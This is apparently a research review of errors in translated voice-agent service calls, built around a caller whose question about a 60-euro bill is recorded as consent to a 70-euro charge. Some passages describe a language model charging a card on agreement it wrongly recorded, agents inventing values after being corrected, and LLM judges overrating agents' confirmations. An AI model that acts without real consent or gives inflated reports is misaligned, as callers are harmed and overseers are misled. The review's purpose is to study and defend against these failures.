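The table covers three results from 2026. *Telephony Voice Agent for Banking Services* (Dhagat, Dabhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a telephone banking agent. Krisp (2026), which sells call translation, published figures from a healthcare customer in a press release. The news site iAfrica reports on Untapped AI, a South African company that makes voice agents and owns a call centre.

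| Source | Result | Who measured it | Number of calls | Wrong names, amounts or permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhagat and colleagues | 90% of tasks completed | The developers | Not given | Not counted |
| Krisp | 96% translation accuracy, 90% of calls completed without an interpreter | No outside evaluator named | Not given | No count published |
| iAfrica | More callers drop off when they hear robotic or foreign voices | Untapped AI | Not given | No count published |

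The banking agent is a prototype from a university in India, not a bank's live service, and it works in English without a translator. It correctly recognised the caller's intent in only 70 per cent of common banking requests, so the 90 per cent completion rate may include callers who had to repeat themselves. Its design also avoids some of the hardest recognition problems. It looks up the account from the caller's telephone number, lets the caller key in a PIN, and handles tasks such as checking a balance or blocking a card, which don't require the caller to say an amount. A bank that added payments to new recipients couldn't assume that 90 per cent of those payments would succeed.

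Krisp's figures do come from live calls and involve translation, so they are more relevant to Núria's situation. But the press release doesn't define "accuracy". If it meant that 96 per cent of sentences were correct, and errors were independent, only 44 per cent of 20-sentence calls would have no mistakes (0.96²⁰). If the other 4 per cent consisted mostly of awkward phrasing, nearly every call could have gone well. The 90 per cent figure is the share of calls that finished without a human interpreter, which can happen even when the translation contains an error that nobody notices.

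Krisp also reports no patient safety or experience incidents, but it doesn't give the number of calls, so we can't tell how rare incidents are. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the true rate could be as high as about 3 per cent if there were 100 calls, or about 0.03 per cent if there were 10,000. Both limits assume that someone would have noticed and reported every incident. The release says that bilingual linguists confirmed separate benchmark scores, but it doesn't say that they checked the live calls.

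The South African reports describe problems without measuring them. *Lost in translation* (Mazodze, 2026) reports warnings from researchers and local companies that imported voice agents handle the country's accents and languages badly. Untapped AI's drop-off data measure how many callers leave, but provide little evidence about errors in the calls of those who stay. Untapped AI's agent works in English and Afrikaans, and asks callers who switch to an African language to switch back. This avoids a bad translation, but a caller who can't explain the problem in English or Afrikaans gets no help, and an error count would miss that call.

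In another iAfrica report, the telephone company Euphoria Telecom says that transcription programs often mistake Afrikaans for Dutch and produce unreliable summaries. Translation software for these calls is beginning to appear. Lelapa AI's *Vulavula Live* offers live translation between isiZulu and English to selected companies. Its early customers could provide useful evidence by publishing error counts by language and type of value.

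### Evidence from health care

Researchers have studied translation in health care more than in customer service. The Signal's *How Language Barriers and AI Translation Can Affect Informed Consent in Healthcare* (2026) cites a systematic review that found software was 83 to 97.8 per cent accurate when translating from English, but only 36 to 76 per cent accurate when translating into English. These figures come from a newspaper's summary of the review, and the wide ranges may reflect different languages, programs and ways of counting. If the same gap exists in service calls, the company's messages to Núria would usually be more reliable than the English version of what she says, which is the version the company acts on.

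Records of consent can be incomplete even when human interpreters are available. The Signal also describes a study of a hospital with staff interpreters. The hospital had full consent documentation for 28 per cent of patients with limited English who underwent invasive procedures, against 53 per cent of English-speaking patients. Missing paperwork makes a misunderstanding harder to find later, though it doesn't prove that the patient misunderstood.

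American health rules require a qualified person to review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights or when accuracy is essential, according to National Law Review's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services*. In an emergency, the review may come afterwards. In a customer service call, a later review could correct the record or lead to a refund, but it would come too late to prevent a mistaken charge.

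Healthcare organisations seem more willing to use AI interpreting for administrative calls. In Boostlingo's *Three in Four Healthcare Leaders Would Turn to AI*, a survey of 123 people in the sector, 85 per cent accepted it for scheduling and billing if a human interpreter was available as backup. Boostlingo sells interpreting services, and the survey measured opinions rather than errors. Scheduling and billing carry less medical risk than emergency care, but they depend heavily on names, dates and amounts.

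### Complaints and incident reports

Public complaints about translation errors rarely contain enough detail to identify which stage failed. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), from an interpreter's blog, collects several serious cases. In 2017, Facebook translated a Palestinian construction worker's "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him and questioned him for several hours. The original was written text, so speech recognition played no part.

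No public case appears to trace an error in a service call from the caller's voice through the transcript and translation to a wrong account change. The Pennsylvania cases come closest because they involve both speech recognition and translation, but a police officer, not a language model, acted on the result.

Better error reporting may come to health care first. In August 2026 the patient-safety organisation ECRI opened its reporting network to errors involving AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Such a network can collect similar errors from many hospitals, but only if someone notices and reports them.

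### Why recorded errors are too few

A company's error statistics include a wrong entry only if the customer notices it and complains, and the company then identifies the cause. Suppose, using invented figures, that software makes 1,000 wrong account entries. Customers notice 400 of them and complain about 200, and the company traces 20 of those complaints to recognition or translation. It therefore records 2 per cent of the errors. It may record the other 180 complaints as billing disputes, and a quick refund gives staff little reason to investigate further.

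Some errors are hard for customers to notice. A misspelt name or a wrong delivery preference may have no effect for months. Callers can be satisfied with a call that failed, as many were in the simulated electricity calls. A customer who complains by phone may have to use the same recogniser and translator that caused the problem.

Court records are also incomplete, because police searches that find nothing usually don't lead to a criminal case, so nobody asks a judge to examine the translation. Published opinions therefore can't show how often drivers misunderstand a translated request, or how often callers misunderstand one without being harmed.

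Stored transcripts can also hide an error from an investigator. In Núria's case, the transcript, the translation and the payment record all have the same wrong amount, because the later two copied it from the first. If the company has deleted the audio, an investigator may take the matching records as proof that she said seventy. To find the original mistake, the company has to keep the recording, or at least the recogniser's other candidates for the amount.

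## Studies of checks made with the caller

While a caller is still on the line, a company can ask her whether she said sixty or seventy, but it can't settle the question later if the recording is gone. She knows what she said and what she wanted, and she can answer without seeing the transcript or understanding English. How much this helps depends on how the software words its question and on what happens to her answer, which usually passes through the same recogniser and translator as her first sentence.

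### Reading a value back

In a read-back, the software repeats a value or an action to the caller and waits for confirmation before it acts. If the recogniser wrote *setenta* for *sesenta*, the read-back repeats the mistake, but Núria can hear it and object. She can also catch an amount that the translator got wrong in English.

In a cascade that works through English, the translator may change the value again when translating back into Spanish. The table shows what can happen to a caller who wants to pay 60 euros and listens carefully.

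| Amount in the command | Amount the caller hears | Caller's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | *setenta* | No | The caller can correct the error |
| 70 | *sesenta* | Yes | The company charges 70 euros and has a "yes" on record |
| 60 | *setenta* | No | The caller objects to a correct amount, and the model may change it |
| 60 | *sesenta* | Yes | The company charges the right amount |

A company can avoid most of these mismatches by not using machine translation for the sentence. A Spanish speaker writes it once, and ordinary software fills in the amount from the pending command. The speech synthesiser can still make errors. In Ray and Barres's tests, 2.1 to 4.1 per cent of the agents' utterances had a clear speech defect, depending on the system. A caller can catch an error in an amount she already knows, but not in a confirmation code she is hearing for the first time. She also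 can't hear that the company has written "Bives" for Vives, because the two names sound the same in Spanish.

### Asking about the amount and about permission

Núria has only asked a question. If the agent asks "Setenta euros, ¿correcto?" (seventy euros, correct?), she will probably answer "No, sesenta" (no, sixty). The software then corrects the amount and charges her 60 euros, although she hasn't agreed to pay anything.

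"Shall I charge seventy euros to your card now?" checks both the amount and her permission, and Núria can answer that she was only asking. A bare "no" is ambiguous, because she may be rejecting the amount, the card, the date or the whole charge. The agent should then drop the proposed charge and ask what she wants, rather than assume that only the amount was wrong.

The Spanish wording matters too. "Le cobro setenta euros ahora" can be a question or an announcement, depending on the synthesiser's intonation, but "¿Quiere que le cobre setenta euros ahora?" (do you want me to charge you seventy euros now?) is hard to hear as an announcement.

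These are explicit read-backs. In an implicit one, the agent mentions the value while moving on to something else. *Metrics for Evaluating Dialogue Strategies in a Spoken Language System*, from the 1990s, describes a system that confirmed the departure and arrival cities by asking what time the caller wanted to leave. This saves a turn, but a caller who hears the wrong city has to interrupt. Suppose an agent tells Núria, "I'll put the seventy euros on your card. Anything else?" If she says "no", meaning nothing else, the software may treat her lack of objection as permission. Implicit read-back therefore suits payments less well than details that are easy to change later.

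### Whether people hear the mistake

A read-back works only if the caller listens. Nowrin and Vertanen (2024), in *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, measured how well people detect recognition errors by listening. They had 48 native English speakers record 40 short sentences each. Google's recogniser transcribed them with a word error rate of 15 per cent, and a synthesiser read each transcript aloud once. The participants then said whether it matched the sentence they had been given.

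| How the synthesiser read the transcript | Correct verdicts | Time to listen and decide |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 80% | 4.5 seconds |
| Always slower | 76% | 5.4 seconds |
| Slower only when the recogniser's confidence was low | 85% | 4.9 seconds |
| Beep first when the recogniser's confidence was low | 79% | 5.4 seconds |

Only the difference between 85 and 76 per cent was statistically significant. Slowing down for uncertain results is easy, so it may be worth trying, but the experiment doesn't show that it works better than normal speed.

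The 80 per cent figure includes verdicts on transcripts that had no errors, so it is not the share of errors people caught. When participants had to point out the errors, they found 49 per cent of them. They located 62 per cent of the missing words and 49 per cent of the wrong ones, but only 2 per cent of the words the recogniser had added. Even so, 94 per cent of participants agreed that errors were easy to identify at normal speed.

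A caller may do better than this when checking a single amount, because it is much shorter than a sentence of five to ten words and the money is her own. She may also do worse, because she has no written sentence to compare with what she hears and may be cooking or driving. A company should at least avoid reading back a name, an account number, an amount and a date all at once.

### Spelling and keypad entry

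If the caller says no, or the value is hard to recognise, the agent can ask her to spell it or, for an amount, to say the digits one at a time. *Seis* (six) and *siete* (seven) differ more than *sesenta* and *setenta* do, so "seis cero" is a safer way for Núria to say 60. Spelled names need to bypass translation, because letter names differ between languages. The Spanish name of *i*, for example, sounds like the English name of *e*.

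The simulated calls by Ray and Barres also provide the best recent measurements of spelling and read-back in voice agents. A text version of the agent completed all 200 tasks, which suggests that the difficulty lies in hearing and correcting the values. In one set of calls, the agents decided when to check a value. In the other, they had instructions to ask for the value, have the caller spell it or read it back, correct it, confirm it, and only then save it.

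The prescribed steps raised the share of values that an agent got exactly right in all three versions of the call (ordinary, noisy and interrupted) by 14 to 31 percentage points, depending on the system. In ordinary calls, success rose from 64 to 87 per cent for easy values and from 44 to 71 per cent for hard ones. The steps added 21 to 28 seconds per call, or roughly 100 seconds for each additional value the agent got right. Even with the steps, the agents succeeded in all three versions for only 37 to 54 per cent of tasks.

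When the agents could choose whether to check a value with the caller, GPT-Realtime-2, at its highest reasoning setting, and Google's Gemini model checked about two thirds of the values they had misheard and half of those they had heard correctly. Grok checked nearly everything. Each agent's success rate was 15 to 28 points lower with the voice it handled worst than with the one it handled best, but none checked more often with the worst voice.

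Only 24 to 37 per cent of the wrong values that agents checked with the caller ended up correct. The next table covers 347 values that the agents first got wrong.

| What the agent did after mishearing | Values that ended up correct |
|---|---|
| No check | 10% |
| Read-back only | 26% |
| Spelling only | 24% |
| Both | 35% |

The agents probably used both checks on the hardest values, so the table may understate how much checking helps. But the simulated caller was ideal in that it spelled accurately whenever an agent asked and corrected every faulty read-back. Many failures happened after the caller had spelled or corrected a value, when the agent repeated its error or made up a new value. Bogavelli and colleagues also found that many of their cascades often failed to respond at all when a caller spelled something out.

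With keypad entry, the caller enters the amount on the phone's keys, so it doesn't pass through the recogniser or the translator. This would have prevented the confusion between *sesenta* and *setenta*. Keypad entry suits account numbers, dates and amounts better than names, and it can introduce other errors. If the system expects cents and Núria presses 6 and 0, she enters 60 cents instead of 60 euros. She may also press the wrong key or have no hand free. Entering an amount doesn't authorise a charge, so the system still has to ask permission, for instance by having her press 1 to pay 60 euros now or 2 to pay nothing.

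### Asking only about the doubtful part

Checking every value takes time, so in targeted clarification the software asks only about the words it is likely to have misheard. *Recovering From Parser Failures*, another study from the 1990s, tested this in speech translation, with questions such as "Is two o'clock the time of being busy in your sentence?" The accuracy of the system's interpretation of speech rose from 52 to 64 per cent with up to 10 questions and to 72 per cent with up to 25, though few callers would answer that many.

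Newer methods are designed to match the question to the type of error. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive for Uncertainty*, trained small detectors to tell from a recogniser's internal states whether the sound was poor, the word was unfamiliar or a word was missing. If the sound is poor, a language model asks the speaker to repeat the words or find a quieter place. If the word is unfamiliar, it asks for an explanation or a spelling. The researchers tested the method in English with simulated speakers and up to three rounds of questions.

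| Speech | Word error rate before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Financial conference calls with added noise | 17.6% | 12.1% |
| Indian-accented English, replies in a clear standard voice | 6.1% | 4.7% |
| Indian-accented English, replies in the speaker's own accent | 6.1% | 5.2% |
| Newspaper text read aloud | 4.2% | 3.8% |

The two rows for accented speech matter for customer service because a real caller answers in the same accent that caused the problem. The gain from asking questions was about a third smaller when the answers were also accented. For the newspaper text, a language model that corrected the transcript without asking questions did about as well, so questions helped mainly when the sound or the accent was difficult.

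The detectors flagged 58 per cent of the wrong words in the clean financial recordings, while a standard confidence measure flagged 24 per cent with about as many false alarms. In accented speech, the detectors flagged 39 per cent and the confidence measure 13 per cent. Even with the detectors, most errors in accented speech therefore triggered no question.

Some errors, such as confusing two words that sound the same, don't go away when the speaker repeats the words. Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026), in *Ask, Don't Guess*, therefore trained a program to find only the errors that a clearer repetition would fix. It compares transcripts of the same English speech from distant and close microphones. When it finds such an error, it quotes the words on either side and asks the speaker to repeat what came between them. For Núria, the question would be "I didn't catch what you said between 'cobran'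 and 'euros'. Could you repeat it?" A language model then changes only that part of the transcript.

On recorded meetings, asking questions removed 23 per cent of word errors when a synthetic voice gave the replies, and 16 per cent when the replies came from the close microphones, which also picked up hesitations and other people. A language model that corrected an N-best list without asking questions removed 6 per cent. The larger gains required about five interruptions a minute. With fewer than two, asking was about as good as correcting the list.

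The speech recognizer may also get Núria's second answer wrong, particularly if she repeats *sesenta* on the same noisy line. An agent that has both candidates could ask her, "six zero or seven zero?", and limit recognition to those two answers.

### When a question is worth its cost

A company can decide with a simple comparison. Let *p* be the chance that a value or permission is wrong, *c* the share of such errors that the question catches in time, *L* the loss from an error that goes through, and *q* the cost of asking. The agent should ask when

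*p* × *c* × *L* > *q*.

Suppose the chance of an error is 0.05, the question catches 0.8 of the errors, a wrong charge costs 30 euros and the question costs 0.20 euros. The expected benefit of asking is 0.05 × 0.8 × 30 = 1.20 euros, six times the cost, so the agent should ask. With the other figures unchanged, asking is worth the cost whenever the chance of an error is above 0.20/(0.8 × 30), or about 0.8 per cent. The earlier calculation with confidence scores left out *c*, the share of errors the question catches, which amounts to assuming that a question prevents every error.

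The experiments suggest that 0.8 may be too high for *c*. The caller has to notice the mistake, the software has to understand her objection, and the agent has to correct the value. If callers notice half of the errors, as in Nowrin and Vertanen's test, and the agent repairs a third of those, as in Ray and Barres's, *c* is about 0.17 and the benefit falls to 0.25 euros, barely more than the cost. This is only a rough estimate, because it combines two quite different experiments. A company can raise *c* by making the agent stop, or hand the call to a person, after an objection it can't resolve. The caller may then have to wait for her payment, but she doesn't get a wrong charge.

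The cost of asking includes call time and the business lost when callers hang up. If one caller in 200 hangs up because of the question, and a lost call costs the company 10 euros, that adds an average of 5 cents per question. Ray and Barres, Peng's team and Parashar's team all used simulated speakers, so their results don't show how many real callers would hang up. Peng's team also tested simulated users with limited patience and found no significant change in the quality of the final answers, but this is weak evidence about real callers.

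A company that counts only its own losses from errors will ask callers to confirm too rarely, so the estimated loss should include what the caller loses. For example, after a wrong cancellation, the company may only have to apologize, but the customer may lose her holiday.

Parashar and colleagues built a similar comparison into their program. It estimates how many word errors a repetition would fix. If *e* is the chance of a fixable error at some point in the transcript, *d* the chance that such an error consists of missing words, and *n* the number of words missing in that case, the estimate is

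*e* × [(1 − *d*) + *d* × *n*].

With *e* at 0.6, *d* at 0.5 and *n* at 3, a repetition would fix 1.2 errors on average. The program weighs such estimates against a fixed penalty for each interruption and a smaller penalty for each repeated word. A service company would also have to weight errors by their consequences, since this formula treats a misheard amount and a misheard "well" alike.

### Letting the caller check the translation

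In back-translation, the software translates the English version of the caller's words back into her own language so that she can check it. This would work badly for Núria. "They charge me seventy euros today" becomes "Me cobran setenta euros hoy", which is exactly what she said apart from the amount. She might notice *setenta*, but she couldn't tell that the English was a statement about somebody else, because the Spanish is as ambiguous as her original sentence. The back-translation also wouldn't show that the language model later recorded her as agreeing to the charge.

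*INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of translated manuals for farm machinery, lists other ways back-translation fails. In early tests, a bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" came back as exactly "tit for tat". The program that translates the text back can also correct an error, which hides it. In a study with 52 users, back-translation made people more confident in their translations but did not improve the translations.

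Other results are more favourable to back-translation. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (2023) found it useful for spotting critical errors in medical instructions. In the experiment by Ki and colleagues, participants who saw a back-translation made better decisions, but they still kept a wrong judgement in 21 per cent of cases and gave up a right one in 7 per cent. Half of the translations in that test were bad, and callers would have less reason to look closely in a service where most are good.

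The agent could instead tell Núria how it understood her: "You're asking whether we will charge you sixty euros today. Is that right?" This makes explicit that the agent took her sentence as a question, which the back-translation doesn't.

The company can also send the caller a message in her language before it acts, such as "You are authorising a charge of 70.00 euros today to the card ending in 4821. Reply YES to accept." Núria can then see a misspelt name and reread the amount. Like a spoken read-back, the message should use fixed Spanish wording, take its values from the command, spell out the month and use the caller's number format. The check fails if the company has the wrong phone number, or if the caller can't read the message during the call or replies without reading it. A message that arrives after the charge can't prevent a mistake.

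### Software that waits for the answer

Even a well-worded confirmation question doesn't protect callers if the language model can charge their card without asking it. A confirmation gate is ordinary software between the model and the company's systems that holds a command until the caller confirms it.

Designers of other AI agents already use such gates. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a web-browsing agent that needs the user's approval for purchases. A written prompt lists the criteria for which actions need approval. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes firmer rules. By default, every irreversible action waits for a person's decision, and the software records the request, the decision and the result. Reversible actions go through a buffer. In customer service, a new delivery preference could wait there until the call ends, in case the caller changes her mind.

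*When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examines confirmation in MCP, a standard for connecting language models to tools, and argues that it helps only if the decision comes from outside the model. A model that has wrongly recorded Núria's agreement to a payment will also write `true` in `charge_card(amount=70, confirmed=true)`, so the confirmation check has to get the answer from her. In MCP, the tool's server can ask the user only if the application can pass the question on. If it can't, the standard doesn't specify whether the server should proceed or refuse, but the server should refuse if the command is a payment.

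The gate must also limit what a "yes" covers. In *SkillGuard* (2026), a user can approve an action once or for the whole session, but the approval keeps the limits of the original rule. SkillGuard's developers didn't test this feature with users. By the same logic, Núria's approval of 60 euros today wouldn't cover 70 euros, or another 60 tomorrow. If the model changes any value after she answers, the gate should ask her again.

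Asking for approval too often can make the check useless. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people see so many requests that they approve them by reflex. It recommends blocking dangerous actions, allowing low-risk ones automatically and asking a person about the rest, based on how much damage an action could do and whether it is reversible.

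### When the confirmation is misread

Callers usually confirm by speaking, rather than by clicking a button as they would on a website, and the recogniser can get this speech wrong like any other. It may write "okay" when nobody spoke, or drop a *no*. If Núria says "sí... no, espere" (yes... no, wait), the software may act on the first word.

In *Voice Agents*, a survey of the field, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe this last problem as one of timing. They call the point at which a provisional interpretation becomes a stored fact, a plan or an executable request the "commitment boundary". It doesn't have to come when the caller stops speaking, so a company can let the agent respond quickly but hold the charge for a second or two so that a late "no" still counts.

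Software can also use the preceding question to interpret the answer. *Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System* (2011) describes a 2001 experiment by Kirchhoff, whose program recognised callers' corrections with 90 per cent accuracy, against a baseline of 81.9 per cent. The most useful clue was the type of statement or question the system had just produced, followed by the caller's words and then the caller's tone of voice. The result is old, but it suggests that a program judging whether "sesenta" is a correction should take into account that the agent has just proposed seventy.

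If the system misses a "yes", it only has to ask another question, but if it mistakes a "no" for a "yes", it makes a charge the caller refused. With the earlier figures of 0.20 euros for a question and 30 euros for a wrong charge, the gate should accept a spoken "yes" only when the chance of a mistake is below 0.20/30, or about 0.7 per cent. A general recogniser may not be that accurate on a noisy line. A key press avoids the recogniser, and the gate can treat silence or an unclear answer as a refusal.

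After the charge, the agent should read the caller the amount in the payment system's record instead of repeating its own command. Xu and colleagues note that executing a command doesn't prove it had the intended effect. If Núria approved 60 euros and hears that the company charged 70, she can object before she hangs up.

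## Studies of review by software and by people

After Núria hangs up, the company will learn of a wrong charge only if she complains or if a supervisor, a bilingual colleague or a program reviews the call. The errors a reviewer can find depend mainly on which records they have.

| What the reviewer has | What it shows about Núria's call | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| English translation and call summary | The summary records an agreement that isn't in her translated sentence | The wrong amount, and that she was asking a question |
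| Spanish transcript as well | Her words could be a question | That she said *sesenta* |
| Recording, for a reviewer who knows Spanish | She asked about 60 euros | Whether the company charged her |
| Account record | A charge of 70 euros against a bill of 60 | Whether she agreed to pay anything |

A reviewer who has only the English can't detect the wrong amount, because a correct "seventy" would look the same. Xiao and colleagues concluded that the museum visitors who didn't speak Spanish relied on faulty translations because they had no way to evaluate them, not because they were confident in them. Telling such reviewers to be more careful is therefore unlikely to help much, since they need another record to compare the English with.

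### Several models reading one transcript

A company might use a second language model to check the first. If the transcript they share contains *setenta*, the second model will also identify seventy as the number Núria said, and adding a third will give the same result.

Models also share errors that don't come from the transcript. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared the mistakes of ten language models used as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between any two. For *n* judges whose errors have the same correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

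*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Ten judges with a correlation (ρ) of 0.21 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, the figure the researchers give. If a wrong transcript misleads all ten in the same way, ρ is 1 and they are equivalent to a single judge.

Choosing better models or another supplier doesn't necessarily help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with programs built for grading, and the two kinds of judge made nearly all the same confident errors.

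A second model is even less independent if it sees the first model's verdict. In *DecisionTraceBench* (2026), a test of how well models track information in spoken business conversations, a second model reviewed 2,366 judgements with the first verdicts in view and raised no clear objection to 2,108 of them. The developers note that this is not independent agreement, and they had people settle the disagreements.

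### Scoring the translation

On a phone call, a quality estimation program can usually compare the translation only with the recogniser's transcript. If the caller said *sesenta* ("sixty") but the recogniser wrote *setenta* ("seventy"), the program compares *setenta* with "seventy" and finds no error. With the correct transcript, it could detect that *sesenta* doesn't mean "seventy".

Han, Duh and Carpuat (2024), in *SpeechQE*, measured how recognition errors affect these scores. For Spanish speech translated into English, they compared a program's scores with reference scores calculated from the correct transcript and a human translation. The correlation was 0.93 when the program was given the correct transcript and 0.89 when it was given the recogniser's. Both sets of scores came from versions of the same program, which probably makes the correlations look too high. When a different program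 supplied the reference scores, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.78.

The loss was larger when the recogniser made more errors. Züfle and colleagues used transcripts of conference talks in which 24 per cent of the words were wrong. For translations into German, a standard program's agreement with human rankings dropped from 32.8 to 27.8, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 100 (perfect agreement).

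A program can also score a translation against the audio instead of a transcript. Han and colleagues trained one that matched human ratings better than transcript-based programs did, although a good speech recogniser followed by a text scorer was still best at locating the wrong words. *HydraQE* (2026) also reports that scoring from audio can beat transcribing first and then scoring the text. Its developers trained the model partly on translations they had deliberately damaged.

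A program can rank ordinary translations well and still miss the errors that matter most to a customer. None of the scoring programs in *REBEAL* (2026) detected when one name had replaced another, because the sentence remained fluent. *INVAR-Agri* cites an earlier test in which a strong quality estimation program failed to detect that negations had been removed. Researchers therefore treat finding errors that change the meaning in a harmful way as a separate task, called critical error detection. *INVAR-Agri* also describes a 2021 competition in critical error detection, where the best English–German system reached a correlation of only 0.55 with the right answers.

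Companies can already buy tools that score translations automatically. Krisp advertises one that rates every translated call on four aspects of quality. In the company's own benchmark, the scores were consistently between 93 and 97. Krisp's announcement doesn't explain the method or report how many wrong names and amounts the tool detects.

### A second recogniser

A second recogniser works from the recording, so it can find errors that a second reader of the transcript can't. *Beyond Word Error Rate* tested eleven systems on the same audio and found that those with similar error rates made different mistakes. Disagreement between two recognisers is therefore a useful warning sign. Agreement is weaker evidence that a transcript is correct, because all eleven systems made some of the same errors, for example on Saudi and Emirati Arabic.

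Suppose that each of 1,000 calls contains one amount. The main recogniser gets 50 amounts wrong and a cheaper one gets 90 wrong, including 20 on which both write the same wrong amount. The two then disagree in 100 calls. The main recogniser is wrong in 30 of these and the cheaper one in 70. The comparison has found 60 per cent of the main recogniser's errors, but more than two thirds of the warnings are false alarms. (All these figures are invented.)

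A company can reduce false alarms by using more recognisers and requiring them to agree. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) did this to look for mistakes in the official transcripts of European Parliament speeches. It flagged a passage only if all four of its recognisers differed from the transcript in the same way, and found 1,113 such passages in 745 clips. This rule misses any transcript error that at least one of the four recognisers also makes.

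A recogniser that is good at guessing likely words may be a poor choice for checking speech for faults. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) tested recognisers on synthetic voice-overs for product advertisements. A listener heard a fault, such as a mispronounced word, in 54 of 208 lines. On those lines, a recogniser useful for checking would produce a transcript that differed from the script. Scribe v2's transcript matched the script word for word on 46 per cent of the faulty lines, Gemini 3.5 Transcribe's on 30 per cent and Azure Speech's on 6 per cent. A recogniser from the Scribe family had the best results in ServiceNow's simulated calls, so the best system for taking calls isn't necessarily the best for checking them.

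*Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (2026) examines cases in which a speech recogniser used as a checker rejects a rare word that a synthesiser may have pronounced correctly. By the same reasoning, if two recognisers disagree about an unusual surname, the second may well be the one that is wrong.

### Comparing values between stages

Ordinary software can compare an amount across the transcript, the translation, the tool call and the account after converting "setenta euros", "seventy euros" and `amount=70` to a common form. Baumgartner and colleagues wrote rules for a similar comparison that allow differences in spacing or punctuation if the exact value is still recoverable, but not a changed digit, unit or date. The checker must also quote the words that support its decision so that a person can verify it.

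Such programs can be quite accurate for numbers and units, according to earlier research cited in *INVAR-Agri*, but names are harder. *REBEAL* describes a program that used clues such as capital letters to recognise which translation errors involved names. It found all 21 such errors in translations from English into Russian, but only 8 of 15 in another language pair and none of 55 in a third, even though it had human annotations showing where the errors were. A company that tested a name checker only on English and Russian could badly misjudge how well it works for other language pairs.

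The software also has to track what each value refers to. *VERITYGATE* (2026) checks texts that a language model writes about structured data, such as credit-card figures, against lists of allowed names and numbers. If the lists contain two cards and the amounts $2,400 and $6,000, a sentence that swaps the amounts still contains only allowed values. A service company should therefore compare values field by field, such as amount with amount and payee with payee.

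Mechanical checks have the advantage of giving the same verdict every time. The three people who rated a sample of 25 *VERITYGATE* texts agreed with each other 74 per cent of the time, and their agreement with the program was barely above chance. Its developers take this as an argument for mechanical checking, but a program can also make the same mistake every time. The transcript, translation and command in Núria's call would always pass because they all contain the same wrong amount, so the software also needs the recording or the unpaid bill to catch the error.

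### The Sprinklr study

Language-model judges can assess a whole call, including whether the agent asked for permission. In simulated calls, a judge like the one used by Meyer and colleagues has a list of what should have happened, but no such list exists for a real call, so the judge must infer from the records what the caller wanted.

Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), of the customer-service software company Sprinklr, compared such judges with people in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*. The study covers 242 conversations with voice agents, 120 in retail and 122 in telecoms. Most of the retail customers wanted to return, exchange, change or cancel an order, and the telecoms customers had problems with picture messages, mobile data or their connection. The study doesn't describe a translation stage. Its conversations follow the design of an earlier Sprinklr benchmark with simulated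 customers, so they are probably not recordings of real callers.

Three trained annotators and two language models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, scored the conversations by the same written rules. Working from logs, the annotators compared each voice conversation with a typed version and with a description of how the conversation should have gone, marked the recognition errors, and counted the turns the agent needed to recover. Each case took about 24 to 36 minutes.

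The table gives the main results, averaged over three versions of the agent. The "person" is the first of the three annotators, whom Singh and colleagues used as their reference.

| Measure | Type of service | Person | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reached despite a recognition error | Telecoms | 5.1% | 27.0% | 31.7% |
| | Retail | 23.6% | 51.1% | 45.6% |
| Irreversible actions taken only after confirmation | Telecoms | 99.3% | 19.9% | 18.6% |
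| | Retail | 69.4% | 51.1% | 43.3% |
| Confirmation requested when required | Telecoms | 86.0% | 18.7% | 20.4% |
| | Retail | 59.1% | 47.0% | 39.9% |
| Critical details correct | Telecoms | 83.9% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| | Retail | 46.7% | 38.3% | 43.6% |

The judges counted many more goals as reached after a recognition error than the annotator did. In telecoms, they counted five or six times as many. If the same happens on real calls, a company that relies on the judges will underestimate the harm that misheard words cause.

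The size of this gap depends on the annotator, though. The three annotators disagreed more about this measure than about any other. For one version of the retail agent, the second annotator gave a score of 65 per cent, while the others gave 20 and 26 per cent. The second annotator's score was also higher than both judges' scores for that version, which were about 44 and 30 per cent.

By the definitions of the two safety measures, the people were more lenient than the judges, although Singh and colleagues describe them as stricter. The first measure is the share of irreversible actions, such as charges and cancellations, that the agent took only after the customer had explicitly confirmed them. The second is the share of cases requiring confirmation in which the agent asked for it. A high score on either means a safer agent. *MM-tau-p²* (Purwar and Choudhary, 2026), the benchmark that introduced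 these measures, sets a target of about 100 per cent for the first and treats any unconfirmed irreversible action as a critical failure. The annotator's scores therefore mean that the telecoms agent was almost perfectly safe, while the judges' scores mean that it failed about four times out of five.

Singh and colleagues suggest that transfers to human staff explain part of the difference. If a customer's SIM card is locked, transferring the call may be the safe choice. A judge may give the agent credit for that or mark it down for not finishing the task. All three annotators gave the telecoms agent high safety scores, so the gap isn't due to one unusually lenient annotator.

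The study doesn't establish who was right. For the first safety measure, an engineer could settle much of the question by listing every irreversible command in the logs and checking whether the customer confirmed it beforehand. The engineer would still need judgement to decide whether "okay" was a confirmation, but not to count the commands.

Singh and colleagues propose correcting the judges' scores to match human ones. Multiplying GPT-4.1's telecoms score for irreversible actions by five would bring it level with the annotator's, but the company still wouldn't know which customers it had charged without permission. The researchers also measured agreement on averages, not on individual conversations. Two reviewers who each fail half the calls agree perfectly on average, even if they fail different calls.

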